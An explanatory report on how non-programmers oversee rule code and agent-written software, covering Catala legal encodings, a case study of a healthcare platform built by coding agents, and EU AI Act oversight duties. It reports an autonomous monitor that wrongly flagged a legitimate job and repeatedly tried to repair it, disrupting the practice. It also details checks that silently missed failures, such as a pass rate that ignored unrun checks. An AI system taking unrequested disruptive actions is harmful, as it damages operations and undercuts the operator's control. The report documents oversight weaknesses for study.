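*CatalaBlocks* (Russo, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a visual version of Catala helps legal professionals write statutory rules. Those who used blocks worked faster, wrote more accurate code and were more confident that it matched the law than those who used ordinary Catala. This is better evidence about people like the pharmacist than the results from earlier block editors, because the participants were experts in the subject of the code. However, the participants were writing rules, and someone who can write a correct rule may still miss a fault in someone else's.

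### Errors and disagreements that remain

Merigoux and colleagues also wrote the French family benefits rules in Catala and compared the results with those of the government's online simulator. The results matched. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read its source code. They found that it lacked an exception to an income cap for families with one child in France's overseas territories. The comparison had missed this error, presumably because it included no such family. The simulator's developers corrected the code once they learned of it.

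Merigoux and others later applied Catala to French housing benefits and found small interpretive choices there. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), they found these through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing the outputs of two programs. Comparing outputs can't reveal a choice that both programs make.

Lawyers may also disagree with each other. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports on three legally trained coders who put an Australian law on financial products into code. It cites earlier work in which coders with similar legal training, working together, encoded the same text in significantly different ways, and a study that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision. So even with a lawyer in the pair, the code may contain one lawyer's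 reading of the law. Two pharmacists could likewise disagree about a patient whose test took place at another hospital.

In *Machina Pauliana* (2026), researchers wrote Dutch insolvency rules in Catala by hand and used a language model only to supply the inputs, including judgements about vague legal concepts. People can inspect the rules, but they still have to check the model's judgements in each case.

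### A healthcare platform written by agents

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a healthcare platform that handles scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking. An operator with no formal training in software directed the coding agents that programmed it. Lindsey Ferris and Sierra Bonilla used two interviews and six months of project records to reconstruct how she controlled the work. They don't give her profession, so she may not have known the practice's work as well as the pharmacist knows her own.

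A new feature went through these steps:

1. The operator described what she wanted, and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
2. The agent wrote the code and ran the project's tests.
3. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the change.
4. The operator tried the feature in staging, a private copy of the platform.
5. She decided whether to release it.

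Agents could also suggest lessons at the end of a session, but only those she approved became rules for later sessions. The pharmacist could approve a rule that her agent must never drop patients with missing dates without asking her. If the agent followed it, the rule would protect future lists too.

The agents couldn't access the platform's live data. For difficult decisions, the operator could ask models from several companies the same question and compare their answers. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so the project recreated known faults to see whether the tests would catch them.

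Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had built up this way with four outside lists of security risks and requirements, including the US rules on health data. Nobody had consulted these lists while creating the checks, yet the checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82 per cent). The lists are public, so the models may have learned them in training. More importantly, an item counted as covered if a check for it existed, which doesn't show that the check worked.

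Some of the project's checks could miss problems. Several backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without showing a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 80 of 100 checks passed and the other 20 never ran, the report would show 100 per cent. The operator would have no sign that 20 checks were missing, just as the pharmacist had no sign of her missing 12.

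In the most serious incident, a monitor that could act on its own incorrectly flagged a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. If the monitor had only sent the operator a message, the false alarm would have taken her a few minutes to deal with.

The operator could notice faults herself on pages she could try, explain them to the agent in English and refuse the release until the agent had changed the code. For backups and audits, she relied on software to detect problems and on agents to explain them. A second agent's opinion was only partly independent, because that agent came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code.

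This is a single case, and the operator helped to shape the account. She had built both the system and the rules for supervising it, and she was the only person interviewed. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that this may have made their interpretation too favorable, and they checked her statements against the records where they could. But those records came from the same project and can't reveal faults that nobody found. The study had no comparable platform with a programmer in charge, so it can't show whether her methods reduced the number of defects or made the platform secure.

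### What the EU requires of overseers

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who receives public benefits, but do not require overseers to read code. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

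Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including some medical devices.

The blood-test script may fall outside these rules. Listing patients for a pharmacist to follow up isn't necessarily a high-risk use, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people. A script written by an agent is harder to classify, because an AI system chose some of its rules but the finished script runs like any other program.

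Where the duties apply, an organization has to decide what competence its overseers need. The law students had little control over the code, although they understood bankruptcy. The platform's operator could block a release but couldn't judge a backup for herself. A hospital could assign a pharmacist and a programmer to oversee a system together, but it would have to decide whether the pharmacist can stop a script that the programmer considers correct.
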